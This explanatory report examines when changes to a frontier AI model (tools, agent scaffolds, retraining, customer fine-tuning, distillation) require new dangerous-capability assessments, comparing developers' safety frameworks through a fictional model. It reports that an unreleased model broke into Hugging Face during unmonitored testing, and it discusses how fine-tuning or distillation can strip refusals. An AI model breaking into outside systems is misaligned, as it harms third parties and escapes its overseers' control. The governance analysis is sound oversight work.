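# When Changes to an Assessed AI Model Require a New Risk Assessment

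## What developers assess, and what can change afterwards

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before release, the companies that build them test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. They continue to change the model after release. Within months, it may be able to browse the web, speak, and run inside a product that works unattended for hours. The developer may also have replaced it with a revised version under the same name, or begun to let customers retrain it. Some of these changes leave the earlier test results valid, while others make them close to worthless.

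Repeating every test after every change is hardly practical, because the most realistic tests need human volunteers, experts and a lot of time. Instead, developers' published policies, and more recently rules in the EU and California, set conditions, or triggers, under which a new assessment or a new report is due. The central question is how to tell whether a particular change to a model required a new assessment and whether the developer carried it out.

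### From training run to chat product

Suppose a company builds a model named Larch. (Larch and all its test scores are fictional.) Larch starts as a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, the company feeds the network a vast quantity of text and images while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed. The company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. It can run any checkpoint as a model in its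 own right, so even before release, the name "Larch" can refer to several different models.

After pre-training, Larch contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. The company fixes this in post-training, using fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones). Larch learns to follow instructions, reason in steps and refuse certain requests, and it may also pick up new skills. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, and from extra computing power when the model runs, rather than from larger models alone. These are also the parts of the process that a company can most easily repeat after launch.

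The finished weights are just a file, so the company puts software around them to sell Larch as a chatbot. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. Tools are programs that Larch can use, such as a calculator or a search engine. A scaffold is software that feeds each result back to the model and asks for its next move, which lets the model plan, use tools and work through many steps. Safeguards are protections against harm. They include behavior trained into the weights, such as refusing requests, and measures outside the weights, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who may sign up.

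The model together with all of this is a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *AI Safety* (2026) applies the same distinction to failures. A model-level failure lies in how the model interprets and pursues a goal, while a system-level failure lies in the scaffold, the permissions or the oversight. One system can also be a component of another. For example, an agent with its own scaffold and safeguards can become part of a larger product, and assessing the agent is then only part of the assessment that product needs.

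### How an assessment leads to a release

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards it will require if it finds them. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. Most of the frameworks rest on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which the company commits to certain measures if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. That condition is called a capability threshold. A typical threshold is, roughly, that the model can give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon. Some frameworks have more than one level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), for example, defines High as an ability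 that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as one that could open unprecedented routes.

The company runs a capability assessment on Larch, meaning a set of tests and a judgment about what they show. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 account of practice among the large developers that belong to the forum, describes three common methods. The one that takes the least work is comparison with an older model that the company already judged safe enough to release. If Larch scored consistently lower than that model on biology tests, the company could stop there. Larch scores higher, so the company looks for bottlenecks, which are skills that experts believe would-be attackers need to cause serious harm but now lack, such as practical laboratory skill. The most direct method, which also takes by far the most resources, is to simulate a threat.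 Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of a weapons project, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

Suppose Larch's bottleneck test has 100 questions on what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. Practising virologists average 55 correct answers. The company set its threshold for concern at 50 beforehand, and Larch gets 40.

That number depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. A model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. Developers therefore often test a special version that rarely refuses, and may add fine-tuning, careful prompts and tools of the kind a real attacker could obtain. Even then, they must use judgment to infer risk from the score. The Frontier Model Forum says that one of the hardest parts of the assessment is deciding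 what level of performance would lower the barriers to an attack. Comparison with human experts is only one of the standards in use.

The result then goes to the people who decide on release, usually senior executives. If Larch had crossed the threshold, some frameworks would have prescribed a set of safeguards, and others would have required a second assessment of the risk that remained with safeguards in place. If the safeguards fell short, most of the policies that METR compared would have required the company to withhold the model. Larch scored 40 out of 100, so the company concludes that it is below the threshold and puts it on sale in March with ordinary protections. The testers obtained that score from one checkpoint, with one set of tools and a certain amount of effort.

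### Six changes to one model

In March Larch is a text chatbot with no access to the internet. By December the company has changed it in six ways. Each change produces a derivative of Larch, a model or product made by changing an assessed model's weights, tools, inputs, outputs or access.

The chatbot first gets a web browser, while the model's weights stay the same. Larch can now look up papers and protocols that it never memorised, and its score on the 100 laboratory questions might rise from 40 to 52, above the company's own threshold. It might equally stay at 40, if the questions depend on practical lab experience that nobody has written down. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of how models behave under different kinds of access, found that search changes a model's output and that accuracy scores miss some of the difference. This is a reason to measure how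 browsing affects Larch rather than guess.

In May the company launches an agent product, in which Larch uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, as OpenAI's Deep Research and ChatGPT agent do. Larch now has a new scaffold, wider permissions and some extra training on long tasks, so both its weights and the system around it have changed. Risk may rise because Larch can now perform steps it could previously only describe, or it may fall if the product works in a sealed environment and asks the user to approve every payment and message. In tests on six models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds that preserved a task's content left measured safety nearly unchanged, while those that broke up its structure could reduce safety, by amounts that varied widely between models. The study measured how safely the models behaved rather than their dangerous capabilities, but its results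 make it hard to vouch for an agent based on tests of the model without its scaffold.

The company could next add voice to Larch in either of two ways, which look alike from outside. It can place a speech recogniser and a speech generator around the existing weights, or it can train new weights that take in and produce sound directly. Neither is likely to add much to Larch's knowledge of virology. The risk may instead come from, for example, imitating a real person, or from filters that the company built for text and that work less well on speech. But the Forum suggests that a new modality, meaning a new kind of input or output, could warrant a thorough assessment if it makes a model more useful to someone doing laboratory work, even if the model's general scores are unremarkable.

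In August the company post-trains Larch again and replaces the weights behind the product, but keeps the same name, price and web page. The new version may only have a warmer tone, or it may be better at biology or more willing to answer questions that the March version refused. Bengio and colleagues describe how capabilities can accumulate over repeated rounds of fine-tuning. A company that compares each version only with the previous one could therefore end up with a model very different from the checkpoint it assessed without ever seeing a large change.

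Then the company lets customers fine-tune Larch. Larch's own weights stay the same, but each customer who uses the service ends up with a different set. Most will produce something more routine than Larch, such as an assistant for insurance claims, but a few could train away the refusals or add a specialised skill. How far the March assessment covers these versions depends on what the testers did. If they worked with a version that rarely refused, and fine-tuned it themselves, they have already seen some of what a hostile customer could get.

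The last change is a cheaper version, Larch Mini. The company makes it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of the larger one. Quantization, another way to cut costs, keeps the same model but stores its weights with fewer digits. Larch Mini has entirely new weights but is probably weaker than the larger model, so comparing the two may be enough. But a distilled model can be unexpectedly strong in one field, and it can gain the larger model's skills without its refusals. Because it costs less to run, a misuser can also make many more attempts for the same money.

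In several of these cases, the danger can grow without any change in the model's ability, because a safeguard has weakened or more people have access. A new capability score would not reveal this. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, treats safeguard testing as a separate task and advises repeating it when a developer fine-tunes the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. By that advice, at least the browser, the agent product and the August update would each be a reason to retest Larch's safeguards, whether or not its score of 40 changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a deployment assessed under restricted access may carry different risks with different users or in a different institutional setting.

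An assessment can also become outdated even if the product does not change. Outsiders keep finding better prompts and building better tools, often soon after a launch. The Forum notes that developers may therefore treat results as valid only for a limited time.

### Assessing, classifying and publishing

Assessing a model, changing its risk classification, and publishing a report are separate acts. Changing the classification means deciding that the model has or has not reached a threshold. People often speak as if the three always happened together, which causes a good deal of confusion about whether a company kept its word.

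In the Larch example, the company repeats its biology test after adding the browser and gets 44. The classification does not change and the company publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot tell that a test took place. For the agent product, the company applies the stronger safeguards before finishing its tests, as a precaution, because it cannot rule out that the product is over the threshold. Several real developers did this with new models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. For Larch Mini, the company publishes a document that repeats the March results and contains no new tests.

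Weeks can also pass between a developer saying that it cannot rule out a risk level and classifying the model. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level in its coming model Astra. It published the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, after further evaluations.

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on the testing and safeguards of a model or product. Some companies call this a model card, and some split the material across several documents. Google DeepMind, for example, has a framework that sets the rules, safety reports that contain the full results for a model, and model cards that summarise those results. The framework went through four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, so anyone checking whether a change required a new assessment has to find the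 version in force on the day of the change.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Bengio and colleagues found few external checks on whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standard way to audit this.

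## Working out what the earlier assessment covers

Larch scored 40 out of 100 in March. By December, the company was selling a browser, an agent and a cheaper version under the same name. Whether the March score applies to any of them depends first on what the company tested, and "the model we assessed" can mean at least four things.

### Four units of assessment

The narrowest unit an assessment can cover is a single set of weights. Under this definition, even slight further training produces a new model, but adding tools or a scaffold does not. A model family includes every version descended from the same pre-training run. A system includes the weights and the tools, instructions, software and safeguards around them. A deployment is a system in use, available to particular people for particular purposes, with safeguards that someone has to operate.

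| Change to Larch | Set of weights | Family | System | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser added to the chatbot | Same | Same | New | New |
| August retraining under the same name | New | Same | New | New |
| Larch Mini, made by distillation | New | New | New | New |
| Unchanged chatbot supplied to biology laboratories | Same | Same | Same | New |

A company that treats each set of weights as a separate model will retest Larch after an update that only made its tone warmer, but not after the addition of a browser, which may matter more. A company that treats a whole family as one model will retest after neither change. Treating each deployment as a separate model misses nothing, but every new group of customers then counts as a new model, and no company could repeat its full tests that often.

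Developers' frameworks mix these units. Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), allows the company to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Google DeepMind has its own test for when a later version of a model needs a new assessment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Meta's framework as promising evaluations that account for how the company plans to release the model.

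There is decent evidence that the system is a separate unit from the weights. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can post-train other models, ran the same models in their developers' own scaffolds and in an open-source one called OpenCode. The developers' scaffolds did better in every case except Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 17.1% in its developer's scaffold and 17.3% in OpenCode. The OpenCode figures come from single runs, so small gaps mean little. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to do without a scaffold what a model of the same size did with one. They fell short, though larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap. The paper also proved, assuming a conjecture in complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search procedure can do things that a model reasoning only briefly cannot.

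The tested model may differ from the product even on the day of release. If Larch's testers used a special version that rarely refuses, as developers often do, the weights that scored 40 were never released. So anyone judging a later change needs to know which checkpoint the testers used, what tools and scaffold it had, how much computing time it got, whether it still refused requests, and when the tests were run.

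### Whether a model can be safe in itself

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model has no access to the page that causes the harm. A developer therefore couldn't make the model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse all emails.

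Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a weapons-builder would ask belong to ordinary bioengineering. An attacker can always withhold the context that would reveal the purpose, so training the model better cannot solve the problem. They conclude that defenses against misuse must mostly sit outside the model, for example in email scanners. They limit the claim mainly to misuse and allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

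On this view, "Larch is safe to release" meant "Larch is safe to release to these users with these protections", so a change to the users or the protections reopens the question of whether it is safe.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. A simpler reason to assess models is that capability and safety are different things. If Larch cannot troubleshoot a virus culture even with every tool and prompt skilled testers can devise, that is useful information about every product built on the same weights, and the company needs to find it out only once. A model-level test also matters if someone steals the weights, because the stolen model will run without the company's filters and monitoring.

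Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing whether someone can misuse a model is pointless, since the answer is always yes, but that testing can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. This seems right, and it suggests that a company can carry a capability result from one product to the next fairly easily, but needs a further argument to carry over the verdict that a product is safe.

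### The argument for relying on an old assessment

Suppose the company wants to launch its agent product on the strength of the March tests. It needs four premises:

1. The configuration it tested was at least as capable as the changed system.
2. The tests measure the harms that the changed system could cause.
3. The safeguards still work on the new product and its users.
4. Nothing that anyone has learned since has undermined the tests.

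New tools and scaffolds cast the most doubt on the premise about capability. Someone else may get more out of a model than its testers did, which is why OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test as a lower bound. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, some of them written by stronger models, on 3,900 test items about what other people believe or intend. The best scaffold brought a large gain without any change to the weights. But different scaffolds corrected different errors, and between them, a group of scaffolds corrected 97% of the bare model's mistakes, more than any one did alone. Some of the gain came from code that exploited regularities in the benchmark, so the gain on laboratory tasks might be smaller. Still, a company that tried one scaffold in March has weak grounds for saying that it found the most Larch can do.

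Incentives make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a developer builds the strongest possible attack with its own model, it may discover a misuse it cannot prevent, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

A company doesn't need to have found a model's maximum capability if it leaves a gap between the test result and the dangerous level that is wide enough to cover whatever the testers missed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) recommended such a "safety buffer" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, with protections starting at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. They cited Anthropic's 2023 practice of counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

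Anthropic has relied on a margin in practice. In a discussion of its 2024 policy under the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of one of its safety teams acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in earlier tests, but argued that the model had been so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. That is a good defense when the distance is large, but outsiders can check it only if the company says how large. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* faulted one developer for saying that it allowed for later improvements without giving the size of the allowance. It added that reasoning models need particular care because a user can often improve their results by letting them compute for longer.

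Forecasts can help set the size of the margin that a lightly elicited test needs. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gave separate predictions on the same benchmarks for low and high elicitation, which differ in how much work goes into scaffolds, tools and prompts. The gap between two such predictions is a rough estimate of that margin.

The premise about harms can fail even if the margin is ample. Larch's 100 questions cover only laboratory troubleshooting. An agent could also contact suppliers, place orders or operate equipment, and the questions don't test whether it can. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system, built from several copies of GPT-4, that searched the web, read the manuals for its hardware and sent instructions to a liquid-handling robot to synthesise chemicals. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an early OpenAI study for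 a similar gap. The study tested whether a language model helped people find information on biological threats, but not whether AI helps an attacker get the laboratory, reagents and equipment they would also need.

A company can work out what its earlier assessment covers if it designed the tests around attacks rather than around the product as it was then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, required the company to map the likely combinations of attacker, method and missing skill, and to argue that it had left out no threat that carried substantial risk. The Frontier Model Forum's threat simulations can also cover a later product if the novices in them had tools like the ones the product now offers. If Larch's novices worked without a browser or an agent, the March result does not cover the new product.

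The premise about safeguards matters more or less depending on why the company thought the model was safe. Larch was below the threshold, and if the tested version rarely refused, that result did not depend on refusals. For a model above the threshold, the whole safety case may depend on safeguards, which transfer badly to new settings. A filter that the company tuned on typed questions may never be applied to the text that an agent reads on a web page. Anthropic's 2025 policy acknowledged that its tests of safeguards might be impossible to pass if the company released the weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning. It also asked for documentation of how a model would meet the same criteria inside a partner's product, where the protections might differ.

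But a failure here does not invalidate the capability result, so the company can keep the March score and retest only the safeguards. Some protections also carry over between products more easily than others. Narayanan and Kapoor think that detecting misuse afterwards, from an account's whole history, is far easier than training a model to refuse the right requests. A company can monitor accounts this way on any product it hosts, but it loses that option once it releases the model's weights.

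The remaining premise, that nothing has undermined the tests, weakens with time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to the post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, this is a problem for safety frameworks because developers justify releases partly by showing that the risk is no higher than some level, and the tests that can show this are running out.

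This objection is weaker against an old, low score than against a new, high one. A weaker model can still fail a test that the best models now pass easily, and Larch's 40 was well short of the maximum. The score would stop being useful evidence if, for example, someone showed that people who score 35 can do the laboratory work, or published a scaffold that raises similar models' scores by 20 points. A company that relies on an old result therefore has to keep checking for such developments.

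### Compute-equivalent gain

How wide a margin should be depends on how much a model can improve after its initial training. Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to estimate this. They called the techniques that produce these gains post-training enhancements and sorted them into five kinds: tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Because these techniques improve scores on different tests, such as mathematics and coding, the gains can't be compared point for point. They therefore converted each gain into an equivalent amount of training compute, the calculation used to train a model.

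The conversion takes four steps. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*. Add the enhancement and measure again. Estimate *C′*, the amount of training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the improved result. Then divide:

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tasks adding the tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to increasing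 training compute more than 5 times, and some to increasing it more than 20 times.

These figures are rough, as the researchers acknowledged. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, which may come from benchmarks chosen to look good. The gain also varies widely by task. The fine-tuning that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT gave a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. The measure works least well for agent scaffolds, because a bare model cannot run code or browse with any amount of training compute, which makes the ratio meaningless. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one scaffold with another instead.

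The numbers are also old, since they describe models from 2023 and earlier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) has since refined the method for measuring gains from training algorithms. It treats the gain as a function of compute rather than a fixed number, because an improvement can be worth more at one scale than at another. The gain from a scaffold might also vary with scale, so a gain of 5 on a small model does not guarantee a gain of 5 on Larch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency threefold each year, but notes that nearly all the enhancements behind such estimates date from 2022 and 2023. *PostTrainBench* and *AI4AI at Test-Time* are more recent, but they measure gains in benchmark results, not in compute.

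### A fourfold rule and a fivefold scaffold

Suppose that Larch's company has promised to retest whenever effective compute rises fourfold. Effective compute combines the amount of training compute with improvements in algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained such a rule, requiring a comprehensive assessment at a fourfold rise or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

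Suppose we count Larch's effective compute in March as 1. The company then replaces the scaffold its testers used with a better one, which gives a fivefold gain in effective compute without changing the weights. The company must retest if the rule applies to the system, whose effective compute is now 5, but not if it applies to the weights, whose effective compute is still 1.

Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model and planned to track it during pre-training. It put scaffolds under the six-month condition, saying it had no metric for such improvements. Under that policy, Anthropic could have waited up to six months to assess the new scaffold, unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for an assessment sooner. The Korean company Naver aims to test every quarter, or earlier if performance has risen sixfold, so it would leave a scaffold that raised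 performance fivefold until the next quarterly test.

Reassessing at fixed intervals is a sensible stopgap if improvement is steady. If enhancements improve a model threefold a year, they produce a gain of about 1.7-fold in six months and fourfold in about 15 months. But a single scaffold that produces a fivefold gain adds almost a year and a half of average progress on the day it launches.

Measuring pretraining alone would also miss the effects of the August update. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a recent proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this measure does not capture the skills in science and coding that reinforcement learning adds. Larch could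 improve a great deal at both without its pretraining loss changing.

A company that counts the whole system still has to choose how to combine gains across fields and which earlier version to use as the baseline. Suppose the scaffold gives a fivefold gain in virology and none in coding. If the company averages the two on a logarithmic scale, the result is √(5 × 1), or about 2.2, which is below the rule's threshold for a new assessment, even though virology is the field the company was worried about. The choice of baseline can also hide a large gain. Two successive changes that each give a 2.5-fold gain could give a 6.25-fold gain together, or less if they overlap, as Davidson and colleagues suspect enhancements often do. A company that compares each version only with the one before it would find a 2.5-fold gain both times and never retest. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by comparing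 with the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment.

A model can require a retest without having become dangerous. Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds 4 points to Larch's biology score. A fivefold gain is about 2.3 doublings, which takes the score from 40 to about 49, so the 10-point margin below the company's threshold of 50 was just enough. A retest at fourfold would have come before the score reached the threshold.

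If Larch had scored 46 in March, one doubling would have used up the margin, and a fourfold rise would have taken the score to 54 before any test was due. The retesting interval therefore has to shrink as the margin does. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for this by letting the company limit further training of a model just below a threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. But that limit applied to training, so it did not cover a new scaffold, which can be added without any.

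## OpenAI's rule for new and updated deployments

Anthropic's fourfold rule at least had a number in it. OpenAI's rule for deciding when a change needs new tests has none. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks at that threshold. Four examples follow. To apply the rule, someone at OpenAI has to answer three questions before a launch:

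1. Is this a new deployment, or a change to an existing one?
2. Could it plausibly reach a threshold in one of the three fields OpenAI tracks, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement?
3. Are the risks at that threshold missing from every existing Safeguards Report?

If all three answers are yes, the launch has to go through OpenAI's capability tests.

Nearly every change passes the first question, so the rule excludes changes mainly through the second, which relies on the term "plausible chance". OpenAI does not define it. Suppose each retraining of Larch moves its biology score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Larch starts at 40 and the threshold is 50, so the chance that one update takes it over the threshold is about 0.6%, which few people would call plausible. After six updates without a test, the standard deviation of the total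 change is 4 × √6, or 9.8 points, and the chance that Larch is over the threshold is about 15%. The wording favors asking about the deployment as it now stands rather than about the latest change, but that only helps if someone tracks the total change since the last test.

### High, Critical and the two reports

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each field, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. High models generally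 need safeguards against misuse before release, though for self-improvement the guidelines list only security controls. Critical models also need safeguards during development.

OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on any model that falls under the rule. The results go into a Capabilities Report, the successor to its Preparedness Scorecard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial with human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.

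Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026, shows why the automated tests may not be enough. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then had Astra look for flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown ones and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI based the Critical rating on all of this evidence.

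Under the rule's third question, once a Safeguards Report covers High risks in biology, an update to the same model needs new biology tests only if it might reach Critical or if the old report no longer addresses the risks. A model already at Critical has no higher threshold to reach. Read literally, the rule would not require new cybersecurity tests for an update that made Astra much better at hacking, as long as the existing Safeguards Report still addressed the risks. That is sensible if the safeguards work equally well on a stronger model, but someone would have to test whether they do.

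OpenAI tells its testers to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". A result from such tests can also cover later products, until better scaffolds appear. OpenAI says it watches for better techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, but it sets no interval for retesting models it has already released.

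### The four examples

The first example is every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term, which left room for dispute when it launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI distinguished between the testing due for frontier models and for fine-tuned ones. Jurinčić, a critic quoted in the article, thought the distinction made little sense for a model that OpenAI advertised as a sort of successor to the one most of its business customers used. A model outside the frontier group can still fall under the general rule, but then someone has to argue that it plausibly reaches a threshold.

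The rule also covers agent products if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". This includes significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, which is a strength, since many frameworks focus on public release. But it is unclear whose frontier OpenAI means. If it means the best system anywhere, an agent that makes Larch far more capable could still fail to qualify because a rival sells a better one.

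The third example should cover such an agent. It is a significant change in deployment conditions, such as adding major features or opening a model to customer fine-tuning, that makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". This is the most workable of the four tests because someone can compare the tools, users and harms in the old report with those of the new product. If the report is specific enough, two people making that comparison should usually agree on whether it still applies.

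The last example covers incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This rule is circular, because OpenAI has to notice an unexpected gain before the rule applies, but the surest way to notice one is to run the tests the rule would require. OpenAI also presumes, in a footnote, that models derived from one below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, which makes the tests easier to skip.

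OpenAI would learn of some gains in other ways. A broad improvement would probably show up in routine tests of coding or mathematics, and customers might report it. A gain confined to virology might go unnoticed, particularly if the public version refuses most questions on the subject. The obvious remedy is to run the automated tests on every update. OpenAI says it adopted scalable evaluations partly to keep up with more frequent releases, so the cost of human trials is not a good reason to skip the automated tests. Each update would also need a version that rarely refuses, but preparing one would take much less work than a laboratory study.

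There is evidence that OpenAI can misjudge what its models are able to do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. Although this was a failure of monitoring during development rather than of the rule for deployments, both depended on someone's prior estimate of a model's ability. An estimate that is too low can lead OpenAI to skip the precaution that would have corrected it.

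### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The group also oversees adherence to the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a launch and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

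OpenAI does not say who first decides whether a change requires a new assessment. For each of the four examples, it is presumably someone working on the launch, who refers doubtful cases to the advisory group to settle. A team that is confident its update is minor would not refer it, so the group would miss confident mistakes, which most need a second opinion.

It is also disputed whether the Preparedness team behind these judgments still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, while OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, outsiders will find it hard to check the decisions, because OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on version 2, concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" and pointed out that readers have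 to read the system cards to learn about the tests themselves.

### What the 2023 version promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a less circular rule, because testing came first and was meant to show whether anything had changed.

| | 2023 beta | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When tests are due | "As often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" | When a deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold not yet covered |
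| Numerical trigger | Effective compute more than doubles | None |
| Fine-tuning by testers | Always, with a version for each kind of misuse | Depends on the access users will have |
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium risk or below after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Regular risk report | Monthly | No fixed interval |

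The beta required a test whenever effective compute doubled, so two successive 2.5-fold gains would each have required one. It did not define effective compute, which makes it unclear whether a better scaffold counted towards the doubling. But in one of its example scenarios, the discovery of a much more effective prompting technique leads the Preparedness team to raise its forecast of cyber risk and ask for an urgent review. OpenAI was evidently prepared to reopen an assessment even when the model's weights had not changed.

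Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised version 2 within a day of its release, in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted on 16 April. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote, objecting that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler also said they were "overall happy" to see the framework updated.

The two texts support Adler's main point. In 2023 OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. In 2025 it made this promise conditional, saying only that testers should match their methods to the access users would have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights the company plans to release. "Quietly" also seems fair, since none of the twelve entries in the change log mentions the removal. The entry on elicitation describes the new approach as more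 detailed.

The loss is limited. The 2023 promise covered fine-tuning as a way to test for the worst a model could do. It did not commit OpenAI to assessing every fine-tuned model that OpenAI or its customers might make. Version 2 still requires a test version of the model that almost never refuses, which achieves part of what fine-tuning would but does not show what the model could do after extra training in a dangerous skill.

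Suppose Larch scores 40 as it is and 47 after testers fine-tune it on laboratory protocols. If customers cannot fine-tune Larch, there is a reasonable case for using the 40. But once the company offers fine-tuning, the margin below the threshold of 50 shrinks from 10 points to 3, and the March report does not show this. Without the stricter test, the original assessment therefore takes less work but covers fewer later changes.

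OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler directly. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its testing policies in connection with GPT-4.1, a spokesperson pointed to several passages of the new framework. This response does not explain why the company removed the old promise.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

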